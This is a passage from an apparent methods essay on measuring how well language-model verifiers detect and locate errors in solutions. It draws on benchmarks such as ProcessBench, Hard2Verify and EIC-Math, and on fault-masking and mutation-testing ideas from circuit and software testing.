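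Hard2Verify also has more open-ended items, such as proofs: about 78%, compared with 10% in ProcessBench. Stronger models wrote its solutions, and its annotators also rejected steps that relied on a result without enough justification. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker verifiers marked nearly every step of these solutions as correct. Noisy labels are unlikely to explain the whole fall in scores, since GPT-5 scored 69.7 on the same task with the same labels. Measuring the effect of injection itself would require comparing planted and natural errors in solutions of similar difficulty and style.

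### What wrong labels do to a localisation rate

Suppose a benchmark has 100 flawed solutions, and its annotators mislocate the error in 10 of them. In the shirt problem, for example, the root error is the multiplication in step 2, but an annotator who works backwards from the wrong change might mark the subtraction in step 3. A perfect verifier would identify step 2, and the benchmark would count this as a failure.

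| Verifier | Matches on 90 correct labels | Matches on 10 wrong labels | Measured localisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the true step | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Names the true step in 80% of each group, never the annotator's wrong one | 72 | 0 | 72% |
| Makes the same mistakes as the annotators | 90 | 10 | 100% |

The perfect verifier has a detection rate of 100% but a measured localisation rate of only 90%. The verifier in the last row is worse, because it names the true step in only 90 solutions, yet it gets the higher score. This could happen if the same model, or a closely related one, helped to write the labels. More generally, if a share y of the labels is wrong, then

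measured localisation rate = (1 − y) × l + y × m,

where l is the share of correctly labelled solutions in which the verifier names the right step, and m is the share of wrongly labelled ones in which it names the annotator's step. With a planted error, y should be close to zero as long as the original solution was correct and the edit introduced a real mistake at the altered step.

For natural errors, y is usually unknown. Yeadon and colleagues examined the 19 solutions where the physicists, the models and the final label all agreed on the first error. Without access to the correct answer, their eight verifiers located the error in 38.2% of these on average, compared with 26.1% of all 107 flawed solutions. If wrong labels were the only reason for the gap, at least 1 − 0.261/0.382, or about 32%, of the labels would be wrong. The true share could be much lower, because people are more likely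 to agree on obvious errors, which verifiers also find more easily. The researchers therefore treat the comparison as a check on their results, not as a corrected score.

Accepting nearby steps does not fully solve the problem of doubtful labels, because it also counts more guesses as correct. When Yeadon and colleagues also accepted answers one step away from the label, the average localisation rate rose by 11.1 percentage points. It would have risen by 13.6 points if the verifiers had flagged the same solutions but chosen the steps at random.

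## What several errors in one solution do to the measurement

One reason to plant errors is that their locations are then known, which is true whether a solution contains one planted error or three. But with three, a verifier's verdict on the whole solution doesn't show how many it found, or which ones.

### More errors give more chances

Suppose a verifier catches any given error with probability p, and that its success with one error has no effect on its success with the others. It misses all k errors in a solution with probability (1 − p)^k, so

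detection rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of catching each error | 1 error per solution | 2 errors | 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 65.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 84% | 93.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

With p = 0.6, the detection rate rises from 60% with one error per solution to about 94% with three, although the verifier is no better at finding errors. A verifier that catches only 30% of errors flags 66% of solutions with three errors, so it can appear stronger than the better verifier, which scores 60% on a single-error benchmark. Differences between verifiers also shrink, with the gap between the last two rows falling from 30 percentage points with one error to about 6 with three.

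If every solution had exactly k errors, we could calculate the probability p of catching a single error from the detection rate D, using p = 1 − (1 − D)^(1/k). But this assumes that the verifier is equally likely to catch every error and that its catches are independent. Real errors probably meet neither condition.

### Mixing kinds of error

Suppose a verifier catches 90% of type A errors and 20% of type B errors. If each solution contains one of each, the verifier misses both with probability 0.1 × 0.8, so it flags 92% of solutions. It would flag 90% if it never caught a type B error, and 95% if it caught half of them. The detection rate therefore gives almost no information about how well the verifier catches type B errors.

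Recovering the rate for type B from mixed solutions would take a very large test. With 100 mixed solutions, the detection rate has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. Type B affects the result only in the tenth of solutions where the verifier misses type A, so the estimate for type B, 20%, has a standard error ten times larger, or 27 points. With 100 solutions containing only a type B error, the standard error is 4 points. Matching that would take about 4,600 mixed solutions, even if we already knew the exact rate for type A.

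In *Self-Guided LLM Reasoning for Error Diagnosis in Vehicle Routing Problems*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted an average of ten errors in each of 20 data files and asked GPT-4.1 to find them. The files described vehicle routing problems, which ask for the best delivery routes subject to limits such as how much each vehicle can carry. In problems where customers had to be served within set times, the model found 95.4% of formatting errors and 90.0% of capacity errors, but none of the errors in the time limits.

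The researchers could see the blind spot because they counted errors individually. The model caught 66.5% of errors overall. If it caught each error independently at that rate, it would flag more than 99.99% of files with ten errors, so a test that scored only whether the model flagged each faulty file would have hidden the blind spot.

### When catches are correlated

A verifier that catches one error in a solution may be more likely to catch another, for instance because the solution is clearly written or covers a familiar topic. If the verifier catches each of two errors with probability p, and the correlation between the catches is ρ, it misses both with probability (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.6, it catches at least one error 84% of the time if the catches are independent, 72% if their correlation is 0.5, and 60% if their correlation is 1, the same as for a single error.

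Correlation can arise simply because some solutions are harder to check. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of errors in half the solutions and 30% in the other half, for an average of 60%. With three errors per solution, it flags 82.8% of solutions, compared with 93.6% in the table above. A developer who assumed independence and worked backwards from 82.8% would conclude that the verifier catches only 44% of errors. With one error per solution, the detection rate is 60%, the correct average.

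Verifiers' judgements of different steps influence one another, at least when they make false alarms. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a method for labelling errors in a model's reasoning, including later steps that inherit an error. When the method wrongly rejected an important early statement, it often rejected many later steps that depended on it. These inherited labels made up 44.48% of its false positives. The method is designed to pass errors on to later steps, so other verifiers may be less affected, but its own step judgements cannot be treated as independent.

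### A real error in the wrong place

Several errors also complicate localisation, because most benchmarks of natural errors accept only the first one as the answer. Take a solution with two errors and a verifier that catches each independently with probability 0.6. It catches the first error 60% of the time, misses both 16% of the time, and catches only the second 24% of the time. In that last case, the benchmark marks the answer wrong even though the verifier has found a real error.

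With three errors, this happens in 33.6% of cases. The localisation rate stays at 60% regardless of the number of errors, while the detection rate rises with each added error, so the gap between the two rates partly reflects how many errors the solution contains.

Hard2Verify shows a large gap between judging whether a solution is flawed and naming its first error. Pandit and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on correct and on flawed solutions. GPT-5 scored 89.7% on the first task and 70.6% on the second, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.7% and 52.5%. When a verifier names the wrong step, that step may contain a genuine later error, a propagated error, or no error. The labels don't separate root errors from propagated ones, so the gap can't be divided among these cases.

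Scoring all errors instead of only the first can also change which verifier looks better. On *AudioProcessBench*, which includes both tasks, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B scored slightly higher than Step-Audio-R1 at finding the first error (54.6 against 53.7) but lower at finding all errors (68.3 against 71.5). Scores on the two tasks aren't directly comparable, since random guessing scores 2.6 at finding the first error and 44.2 at finding all errors.

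### Errors that cancel, hide or give one another away

Two errors can cancel each other out. In the shirt problem, someone buys six shirts at half of $20 each and pays with $100. Suppose a solver computes half of 20 as 12, then misreads six shirts as five. The total is 12 × 5 = $60, so the change is $40, which is correct. Either mistake alone would have given a wrong answer ($28 or $50), which a verifier that checks only the final answer would catch, but that verifier would miss the two together. Here the second error makes detection harder, contrary to the formula.

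*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists this pattern among the ways a solution can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. In one of its examples, a solver introduces an extra denominator and later forgets it.

One error can also hide another. Zhang and colleagues note that a missing section in a data file can make later errors harder to find. They had GPT-4.1 report errors, repaired the file accordingly, and asked again. For the simplest type of routing problem, the share of errors found rose from 87.3% in the first round to 98.0% in the fifth. The repairs may have exposed hidden errors, but the model also had more attempts to find them. Software testers have a related hypothesis, the coupling effect, that tests able to catch single faults will also catch most combinations of them.

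An error may also put the reader on guard for the next one, or lead the reader to stop looking. The detection rate can't distinguish these cases. Consider three verifiers, each given solutions with two errors:

| Behaviour after catching the first error | First errors found | Second errors found | All errors found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 60% | 60% | 60% | 84% |
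| Reads more carefully, with an 80% chance of catching the second | 60% | 72% | 66% | 84% |
| Stops reading | 60% | 24% | 42% | 84% |

All three verifiers flag the same share of solutions, because they behave differently only after flagging a solution. But the second verifier finds over 50% more errors than the third.

### Error count and difficulty

With natural errors, we can't find the effect of the number of errors just by comparing solutions that have one error with those that have several, because weaker solvers tend to make more errors and their errors may also be more obvious.

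Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions, using 2,347 mathematics problems and others in general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Verifiers rejected wrong answers from weak solvers more often than wrong answers from strong ones. Problem difficulty had less effect on this and mainly affected how often verifiers recognised correct solutions. The researchers judged solutions by their final answers and didn't count the errors in each, so the weak solvers' failures could have been easier to detect because they contained more errors, more obvious errors, or both.

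Length is another confound, since a longer solution has more room for errors and more steps to search. Wang and colleagues tested two methods of locating errors on a structured addition task, using Llama 3.3 70B. One method checks steps in forward order, and its score fell from 99.4% to 46.6% as the problem size grew from 2 to 8. The score of their own method, which also uses what follows each step, fell from 98.4% to 56.5%. If longer solutions also contained more errors, readers could easily attribute such a fall to the wrong cause.

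### Counting errors after the first one

To vary the number of errors in a solution, researchers must first decide what counts as a single error. Zheng and colleagues avoid this decision in ProcessBench by labelling only the first error.

Here is the shirt problem again, with two root errors, one in step 2 and one in step 3. Nothing later uses the result of step 3. The columns show the results of applying three benchmarks' rules to this solution.

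| Step | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | AudioProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sale price: 20 × 0.5 = 10 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2. Cost of six shirts: 10 × 6 = **50** | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3. Total saved, at $10 a shirt: **$70** | No label | Wrong | Correct |
| 4. Change: 100 − **50** = **50** | No label | Wrong | Wrong |
| Number of wrong steps | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Under AudioProcessBench's instructions, annotators mark a false claim as wrong only if a later step relies on it or it appears in the final answer. Step 3 therefore counts as correct, and step 4 counts as wrong because it uses the false cost from step 2. Pandit and colleagues mark both steps wrong, because step 3 contains a mistake and step 4 derives from one.

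A verifier that flagged only step 2 would find all the wrong steps under the first rule, a third of them under the second and half under the third. The totals in the last two columns also count root errors and propagated errors together. Mukherjee and colleagues count them separately, and would record two native errors and one accumulation error.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* cuts the solution off after step 2. This leaves only one error in a solution that had several, but that error is always in the last step.

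Suppose the solution adds a fifth step: "Check: 10 × 6 = 60, so the change is $40." Yang and colleagues would mark this step correct because it repairs the mistake, but a rule that rejects every step after the first error would mark it wrong.

Yang and colleagues tested three process reward models on two sets of solutions with correct final answers. One set had no errors, and in the other the solver made a mistake and then corrected it. The best model judged 98% of the first set correctly and 88% of the second, while the weakest fell from 79% to 27%. Yang and colleagues counted the self-corrected solutions as correct, but Yeadon and colleagues count an error even if it is later repaired. Under that rule, many of the same rejections would have been right.

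If a solution may contain several root errors, a verifier that rejects step 4 has to work out whether step 4 is a second mistake or a consequence of the first, which can be hard even with agreed labels. Wang and colleagues prove that a verifier that also checks whether each step supports the next will detect a problem no later than one that only checks steps in forward order, and sometimes earlier. They also prove that forward checks alone can't always find that earlier point, because two solutions can have identical forward check results but differ in where the problem first appears. However, a verifier can detect a problem without finding its source.

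### Experiments that vary the number of errors

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) tests how well models repair programs that contain one to four bugs. The researchers have a language model change one line of a correct program, and they keep the change only if the program then fails its tests. They combine several of these changes to make a program with several bugs. Because they can plant different numbers of bugs in the same program, the number of bugs isn't confounded with solver strength.

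Each bug must be *atomic*, meaning that a smallest possible repair changes one unbroken run of lines. One-line bugs always satisfy this. A longer bug might really be two, so the researchers try undoing parts of the change and discard the bug if a partial repair passes the tests.

The bugs should also be independent, so that fixing one doesn't change the edits needed to fix another. Formally, combining the smallest repairs for each bug alone should give the smallest repairs for the whole program. The researchers place one-line bugs at least three lines apart rather than testing every combination for independence. This makes interference less likely but can't rule it out, since distant lines may use the same variable. When they examined a sample of repairs by hand, they found that bugs had interfered with one another in 1.65% of cases.

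The benchmark measures the share of bugs that a model fixes:

recall = (1/k) × [F(C₁) + F(C₂) + … + F(Cₖ)].

Here Cᵢ is the program with the model's repair for bug i and the known correct repairs for all the other bugs. F is 1 if that program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. A model that fixes two of three bugs gets a recall of 2/3, even though the program with only the model's repairs still fails its tests.

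The pass rate for whole programs should fall as bugs are added, even if each bug is no harder to fix. A model that fixes each of k bugs independently with probability r passes with probability r^k. With r = 0.8, that is 80% for one bug and 41% for four. Extra errors therefore lower the pass rate for repairs but raise the rate at which a verifier flags flawed solutions, because a repair has to fix every bug while a verifier needs to catch only one.

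Test pass rates fell for all nine models as the number of bugs increased. Recall varied by less than 5% on programs from BigCodeBench, which mainly involve calls to software libraries. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, recall depended on the number of bugs, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it rose or fell. According to the main text, bugs become harder to fix as their number grows, but according to a figure caption in the appendix, recall increases.

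The makers had also removed 1,838 of the original 7,589 programs because at least seven of the nine models repaired them perfectly. This could have hidden an effect on BigCodeBench, because one-bug programs are easier to repair perfectly, so those that remained would tend to have unusually hard bugs. But recall was also nearly flat on BigCodeBench before the filtering, so the filtering probably doesn't explain the result.

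These results suggest that success rates for single bugs can carry over to programs with several, at least when the bugs are largely unrelated. But the results are for repair, and the models knew that every program was faulty. The "Single" in PDB-Single, the main test set, refers to single-line bugs, and a program in the set can contain up to four of them.

Zhang and colleagues found that the number of errors had a clearer effect in their routing files. They planted 5, 10 or 15 errors in each file and measured the share that GPT-4.1 found.

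| Type of routing problem | 5 errors | 10 errors | 15 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity limits only, 50 locations | 97.0% | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Capacity limits and time windows, 50 locations | 79.0% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| Deliveries followed by collections, 50 locations | 82.0% | 78.5% | 56.0% |
| Deliveries followed by collections, 100 locations | 76.0% | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The rate fell in almost every comparison, with one small rise in the last row. The formula at the start of this section holds p, the chance of finding each error, constant, but here p fell as errors were added.

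The amount of checking involved may be part of the reason. When the researchers had the model write and run code to analyse each file, it found 99.0% of errors in the simplest problems, even with 15 errors per file. If the errors had mostly hidden one another, the model should have missed many of them even with code.

However, these errors were in the data, such as a missing coordinate or a negative demand, not in reasoning. The researchers planted at most one per location and avoided combinations that would interfere with other checks, so there was little resembling a chain of steps in which one mistake leads to the next. They also had no files with a single error, so the study can't show what happens between one error and five. The debugging results, which cover one to four bugs in a different task, don't contradict this study.

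### Scoring each error separately

Benchmark makers can avoid many of these problems by recording whether the verifier finds each error, as both studies did. The verifier then has to list every error instead of stopping at the first. The makers also need to penalize false reports, because a verifier that listed every step as an error would find every error.

The debugging benchmark measures *precision*, roughly the share of a model's edited lines that were necessary for the repairs. GPT-5.1-Codex fixed 71.7% of bugs by the benchmark's count, but its precision was only 39.7% because it rewrote much more of each program than necessary.

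Matching a model's reports to the planted errors is difficult. The debugging benchmark pairs edits with bugs by comparing their positions, the surrounding lines and the edits themselves, then tests each pair. Yet GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of programs while being credited with fixing only 71.7% of bugs. This couldn't happen if the matching were perfect and the tests caught every bug, because a program that passed would have no bugs left. The researchers examined repairs that passed the tests but received less than full recall. In 70% of them, the model had fixed the bugs but changed too much for the matching to recognise the fixes, and in another 20% a bug had more than one equally small repair.

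Written mathematics has no test suite to settle such cases, so if a verifier objects to the change in step 4 of the shirt problem, someone has to decide whether it has found the wrong multiplication in step 2 or only its consequence. The debugging benchmark isolates each bug by repairing all the others first. Doing the same with a written solution would leave only one root error, making it a single-error test item.

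## From one fault to many: the argument in circuit and software testing

Circuit engineers and software testers have worked with one fault at a time for decades, although real chips and programs often have several. They rely on the claim that tests that catch single faults also catch most combinations of them. The claim has held up well in both fields, but some of the reasons for it don't apply to a model reading a written solution.

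### One wire stuck at 0 or 1

A digital circuit passes 0s and 1s along wires and through gates, which combine them by simple logical rules. Wires can fail in many ways, such as corroding, cracking, or touching the power supply. Engineers usually simplify these failures to the *single stuck-at fault model*, in which exactly one wire is permanently fixed at 0 or 1 and everything else works. Breuer and Carlan (1982), in *State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits*, called it by far the most widely used fault model.

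A circuit with N wires has 2N single faults, since each wire can be stuck at either value. If any number of wires can be stuck at once, each wire has three possible states (normal, stuck at 0 and stuck at 1), so the circuit has 3^N states. One of these is the working circuit, which leaves 3^N − 1 faulty combinations. Three wires have 6 single faults and 26 faulty combinations. A circuit with 1,000 wires has 2,000 single faults, but Malaiya (2020), in *Fault Modeling*, puts the number of combinations at about 1.3 × 10^477. Even a limit of three faults at a time leaves far too many combinations. Breuer and Carlan calculate that 1,000 possible single faults can form about half a million pairs and 166 million triples.

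### When one fault masks another

One of Malaiya's examples is a circuit with three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Its output is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Suppose x₂ is stuck at 1 and x₃ is stuck at 0. The table shows the output for two tests, each of which sets the three inputs and checks the result.

| Inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ | Working circuit | x₂ stuck at 1 | x₃ stuck at 0 | Both faults |
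|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **0** |

The first test detects the fault in x₂ when it is alone, but misses it when x₃ is also faulty, because the fault in x₃ restores the correct output. Engineers call this *fault masking*. The circuit still gives a wrong output on the second test, so an engineer who runs both tests will reject it.

A complete set of single-fault tests misses a combination of faults only if the faults mask one another on every test. According to Breuer and Carlan, such masking requires fairly complex conditions and is uncommon. In some simple circuits, including this one, it provably can't happen.

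Masking is a greater danger when a circuit has redundant parts. A fault in a redundant part may be undetectable because it never changes the output, but it can still stop a test for another fault from working. In *Lecture Slides for ATPG*, Kalla gives this as a reason to test often, before a second fault has time to appear.

Frequent testing also makes the single-fault assumption more realistic, since most faults that engineers find in a working machine will then have appeared alone. But Breuer and Carlan note that a newly made chip is usually much more likely to have several faults than one, because a manufacturing defect often affects many wires. Engineers testing new chips therefore can't assume that faults come singly, and have to rely on single-fault tests to catch combinations. Like a new chip, a model's failed attempt at a hard problem probably contains several errors rather than one.

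Engineers have good practical reasons to keep the model anyway. Many physical defects behave exactly like a stuck wire. One test can cover many faults, because a wrong value has to travel along a path of wires to reach the output, and the test will usually reveal a fault on any wire along that path. A complete set of single-fault tests also exercises the circuit thoroughly. For example, an ordinary three-input gate has to receive at least four of its eight possible input patterns. Breuer and Carlan add that, in twenty years of experience, such tests had also caught many faults outside the model, such as short circuits between wires.

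Malaiya describes the single-fault assumption as good for detecting faults but not for locating them, and the table above shows why. With both faults present, the two tests give 0 and 0, as they would if only x₃ were stuck. An engineer who assumed a single fault would repair x₃ and leave x₂ broken.

### Mutation testing and the coupling effect

Software testers plant faults to find out how good their tests are. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign. The tester runs the same tests on every mutant, and a test "kills" a mutant if it reveals the change. The share of mutants killed is the *mutation score*, which corresponds to a verifier's detection rate on a single-error benchmark.

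The method depends on two assumptions. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) calls the first the *competent programmer hypothesis*, which holds that a competent programmer writes a program that is either correct or close to a correct one. Testers then only need to rule out nearby programs. But a nearby program can still differ from the correct one in several places, so testers also rely on the *coupling effect*, which means that tests that uncover simple errors are often effective at uncovering much more complex ones (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978, *Hints on Test Data Selection*).

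We can write the shirt problem as a program that takes half the price, multiplies it by the number of shirts and subtracts the result from the money paid. The two cancelling errors from earlier become two faults in this program. Fault A multiplies the price by 0.6 instead of 0.5, and fault B counts one shirt too few.

| Test ($20 shirts, $100 paid) | Correct change | Fault A | Fault B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
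| 6 shirts | $40 | **$28** | **$50** | $40 |
| 2 shirts | $80 | **$76** | **$90** | **$88** |

The first test catches each fault when it occurs alone but misses the pair. The faults cancel when 0.6 × (shirts − 1) equals 0.5 × shirts, which is true only for six shirts, so almost any second test reveals them.

Budd and colleagues proved a form of coupling for some very restricted kinds of program. One kind was the decision table, which lists what to do under each combination of conditions. If every rule in the table leads to a different set of actions, tests that kill all the simple mutants also rule out every other table with the same conditions and actions. They showed that the result fails without that restriction by giving two tables that produce the same results on a set of tests that kills all the first table's mutants, but different results on another input.

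For ordinary programming languages they turned to experiments, including one they called "beat the system". They gave 11 programs containing 25 errors to a highly skilled programmer who knew what the errors were. The programmer tried to find tests that would kill the mutants without exposing the real error. This proved impossible for 20 of the 25 errors. A simpler method, which requires tests to follow every branch of a program, would have caught only 8. Three of the five errors that escaped were omissions, such as a missing clause in a condition, which are hard to expose by changing the code that is there.

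### Testing combinations directly

Jeff Offutt tested the coupling effect in the late 1980s and early 1990s by combining simple mutants. According to *The Theory of Composite Faults* by Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, he and earlier researchers found that tests for single changes killed up to 99% of mutants with two changes and 99% of a sample with three. However, all of these faults were artificial, and the tests had been built to catch the single changes.

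Gopinath and colleagues object that the original claim covers only tests that catch *all* simple faults, which few real test suites do. They propose replacing it with the *composite fault hypothesis*, under which a test that detects a fault in isolation will, with high probability κ, still detect it when other faults are present.

They also estimate κ mathematically. Suppose a program works in two stages, g and then h. A fault in g passes a wrong value to h, and some test detects it. If h then becomes faulty too, the test will miss the problem only if the faulty h happens to turn that wrong value into the correct output. If h has n possible outputs and all faulty versions of h are equally likely, the chance of this is 1/n, so

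κ = 1 − 1/n.

With 1,000 possible outputs, one detection in 1,000 is lost, compared with half for a yes-or-no output. The formula is only a rough guide because it treats all faults as equally likely, whereas in practice a programmer is far more likely to mistype a sign than to write an unrelated function.

Gopinath and colleagues therefore measured κ on 25 open-source Java projects. They undid past changes to the code one at a time and kept those that made at least one test fail. They combined these changes into 1,126 random pairs. They estimated κ at 0.999, meaning that almost every test that failed for one of the changes also failed for the pair.

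In one large mathematics library, they combined up to 64 changes. With two changes, an average of 0.03 out of 7.67 failing tests stopped failing, or about 0.4%. With 64, the average was 3.00 out of 220.25, or about 1.4%. Masking was still rare, but it became somewhat more common as faults were added, whereas their theory predicts a constant rate.

0.999 may be a high estimate. Two changes picked at random from a large project often affect unrelated parts of it, so they have little chance to interact. The estimate also gives most weight to pairs that break many tests. In one small project, two thirds of the failures disappeared when the changes were paired, but that result came from at most ten pairs and barely affected the total.

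Some pairs of edits must be treated as a single fault. For example, a line might swap two values by setting (x, y) to (y, x). Changing both letters on the right gives (x, y), so the line does nothing. Gopinath and colleagues count this as one new fault because the program can't be split so that each part contains one edit. Their theory of coupling excludes such cases.

Mark Harman, Yue Jia and William Langdon argued in 2010 that testers should deliberately use *higher-order mutants*, which contain two or more changes. The most useful ones are harder to catch than the simple mutants they are made from, so catching them requires better tests. These useful mutants appear to be uncommon. In 56 of Gopinath and colleagues' 1,126 pairs, fewer tests caught the pair than caught its parts. Only two pairs could replace both of their simple mutants, because every test that caught the pair also caught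 each part separately. Anyone who wants such combinations has to search for them, since random pairing mostly produces faults that are easier to catch.

### Do planted faults stand in for real ones?

Coupling between simple and complex mutants doesn't show that either kind resembles the faults programmers make. The largest test of that resemblance in the early literature was *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), by Just, Jalali and colleagues. They searched the histories of five Java programs for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. From 1,179 candidates, they reproduced and isolated 357 real faults. They also generated 230,000 mutants.

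When developers fix a fault, they usually add or strengthen a test that exposes it. Just and colleagues compared the test suite with and without that test. If the new test also killed mutants that the old suite had missed, they counted the real fault as coupled to those mutants. This was true of 73% of the faults.

The coupling is weaker when the new test didn't run any lines that the old tests had missed. In those cases, 40% of the new tests killed no extra mutants, and the average number killed was only two. Part of the coupling therefore comes from new tests running more of the program and so reaching more faults of every kind.

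Of the 95 faults that weren't coupled to mutants, 32 would have needed stronger or additional kinds of planted change. The other 63, or about 17% of all the faults, had no obvious equivalent among planted changes. In 37 of these, the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm that had to be modified or rewritten. In another fault, the programmer had checked whether u or v was zero by testing whether u × v was zero. The two tests are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but a computer can give zero as the product of two nonzero numbers.

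Just and colleagues also generated over 35,000 test suites automatically to see whether suites with higher mutation scores were better at finding real faults. For 182 of the 194 faults they could analyse, the suites that found the fault killed significantly more mutants than those that missed it, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both suites being compared had run. Mutants were therefore a good way to compare test suites, although many real faults had no corresponding mutant.

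An earlier study, *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005), compared how hard the faults were to detect in eight programs. One, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 38 real faults. The other seven had faults that people had planted by hand, trying to make them realistic. For each program, the researchers drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests.

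| Program | Average share of mutants detected | Average share of other faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Space (real faults) | 75% | 77% |
| Seven programs (faults planted by hand) | 90% to 99% | 63% to 93% |

On Space, the mutants were about as hard to detect as the real faults. On the other programs, the hand-planted faults were harder to detect than the mutants, by 22 percentage points on average. No program had both real and hand-planted faults, so Andrews and colleagues could only infer that the hand-planted faults were probably harder to detect than real ones too.

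Selection explains at least part of the difference. The people who prepared the seven programs had discarded about 38% of the original faults for being too easy to detect and 18% for being too hard. The Precise Debugging Benchmark similarly excludes programs that most models could repair. After such filtering, a detection rate depends heavily on which faults or programs remain.

The match on Space also comes from a single program. Just and colleagues report that Namin and Kakarla repeated the study on the same program with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and real faults. So even for programs, whether planted faults are realistic depends on how people make them.

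### From running a program to reading a solution

In a single-error benchmark, the written solution takes the place of the program and the verifier that of the test suite, so the same counting argument applies. If a solution has N steps and each can contain any one of t errors, there are t × N versions with one error and (t + 1)^N − 1 versions with one or more. Ten steps with four possible errors each give 40 versions with one error and 9,765,624 with one or more. Benchmark makers could produce all the single-error versions, but only a tiny sample of the rest.

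Masking works differently in written solutions than in programs. A test normally checks only a program's output, so it misses two faults that cancel. A verifier that reads a solution's steps can still catch either error. But a written solution has only one set of numbers, so if its errors cancel, nobody can expose them by rerunning it with different ones.

The largest difference is that a verifier may read more or less carefully after it finds an error, whereas a computer runs the same tests in the same way whether the program has one fault or ten. GPT-4.1 found a smaller share of the errors in Zhang and colleagues' routing files when there were more of them, which would not happen with a fixed set of independent checks. Coupling is a claim about how programs behave, so the 0.999 that Gopinath and colleagues measured can't be assumed for a verifier.

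The original coupling effect assumes tests that catch every simple fault, so it doesn't apply to most verifiers. The composite fault hypothesis fits them better. For a verifier, it would mean that a solution flagged for one error is still flagged after someone adds a second error.

Even if this were always true, it would give only a range for the detection rate. If a verifier flags 60% of a set of solutions when they contain error A, and 60% when they contain error B, it would flag between 60% and 100% of them when they contain both, depending on how much the two flagged groups overlap. The formula for independent errors gives 84%, which is within that range, but coupling alone gives no reason to expect that figure.

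The competent programmer hypothesis also needs separate evidence for models. It fits a solution that is sound except for one error, but not a solution whose approach can't work, because no small edit would make that solution correct. Such solutions are much like the 37 faults whose repair meant changing the algorithm.

Researchers could measure κ for a verifier with a fairly small experiment that uses four versions of each solution: the original as an error-free control, one with error A, one with error B, and one with both. The value of κ is the share of solutions flagged with A alone that the verifier still flags when B is added. Since a model may give different verdicts on the same text, the verifier would have to read each version several times to separate the effect of the second error from chance. The researchers would also have to record which step the verifier names each time, or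 they could make the same mistake as the engineer who repairs x₃ and leaves x₂ broken.

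## One error type at a time, and what still varies

If each flawed solution in a test set contains only one kind of error, every miss shows which kind the verifier failed to catch. The test's makers can then calculate a separate detection rate for each kind, such as wrong multiplications or wrong formulas. This list of rates is the verifier's *profile*. Two verifiers that both catch 80% of errors may have very different profiles. A developer might be able to fix a verifier that misses only arithmetic slips just by giving it a calculator, but that wouldn't help one that overlooks missing steps.

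### Nine types of error in EIC-Math

EIC-Math, the dataset the shirt problem comes from, is an early example of this design. In 2024, Li and colleagues defined nine types of error. For each type, they had GPT-4 alter 100 correct solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K and 100 to exam problems from MathQA, producing 1,800 flawed solutions in total.

Each error type had a rule that limited what GPT-4 could change. For a calculation error, it changed the result of one step but left the numbers and operators in the expression alone. For an operator error, it swapped one operator and worked out the new expression correctly. In the shirt problem, 10 × 6 = 50 is a calculation error and 10 + 6 = 16 is an operator error. GPT-4 also had to recompute any later step that used the altered result and make sure the final answer was wrong.

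Li and colleagues allowed only one type of error in one step "to simplify the evaluation process" and left combinations of errors mostly to future work. The table shows how often three models flagged each type, averaged over four tasks. One task only required the model to classify the solution as correct or incorrect. The others also required it to identify the wrong step, identify the type of error, or correct the solution.

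| Type of error | What goes wrong | GPT-4 | GLM-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The result of a correct expression | 68.1% | 46.8% | 36.6% |
| Contradictory step | A number copied wrongly from an earlier step | 93.4% | 85.9% | 64.0% |
| Missing step | A necessary step is absent | 93.5% | 87.8% | 52.5% |
| Counting | A count, such as the number of days | 95.5% | 83.9% | 51.8% |
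| Hallucination | An invented fact | 96.8% | 94.9% | 64.5% |
| Context value | A number copied wrongly from the question | 98.6% | 93.3% | 58.1% |
| Unit conversion | For example, 50 minutes in an hour | 98.8% | 88.4% | 35.4% |
| Operator | For example, plus instead of times | 98.8% | 94.9% | 61.9% |
| Formula confusion | For example, perimeter instead of area | 99.5% | 97.5% | 62.9% |

GPT-4 detected only 68% of calculation errors but at least 93% of every other type. For GPT-3.5, however, unit conversion errors were as hard to detect as calculation errors.

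Given only the GSM8K questions, GPT-4 answered 94.7% correctly. But when asked only whether a given solution was correct, it flagged just 61% of the GSM8K calculation errors. The flawed solutions had wrong final answers, so GPT-4 could have caught nearly all of them by comparing those answers with its own. It presumably checked that the reasoning and expressions made sense but did not recompute the arithmetic.

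A follow-up test shows that mixing error types within a solution would have hidden this weakness. Li and colleagues prepared 50 solutions, each with a calculation error in one step and a context value error in another. GPT-4 flagged 98% of them, the same as its rate for context value errors alone.

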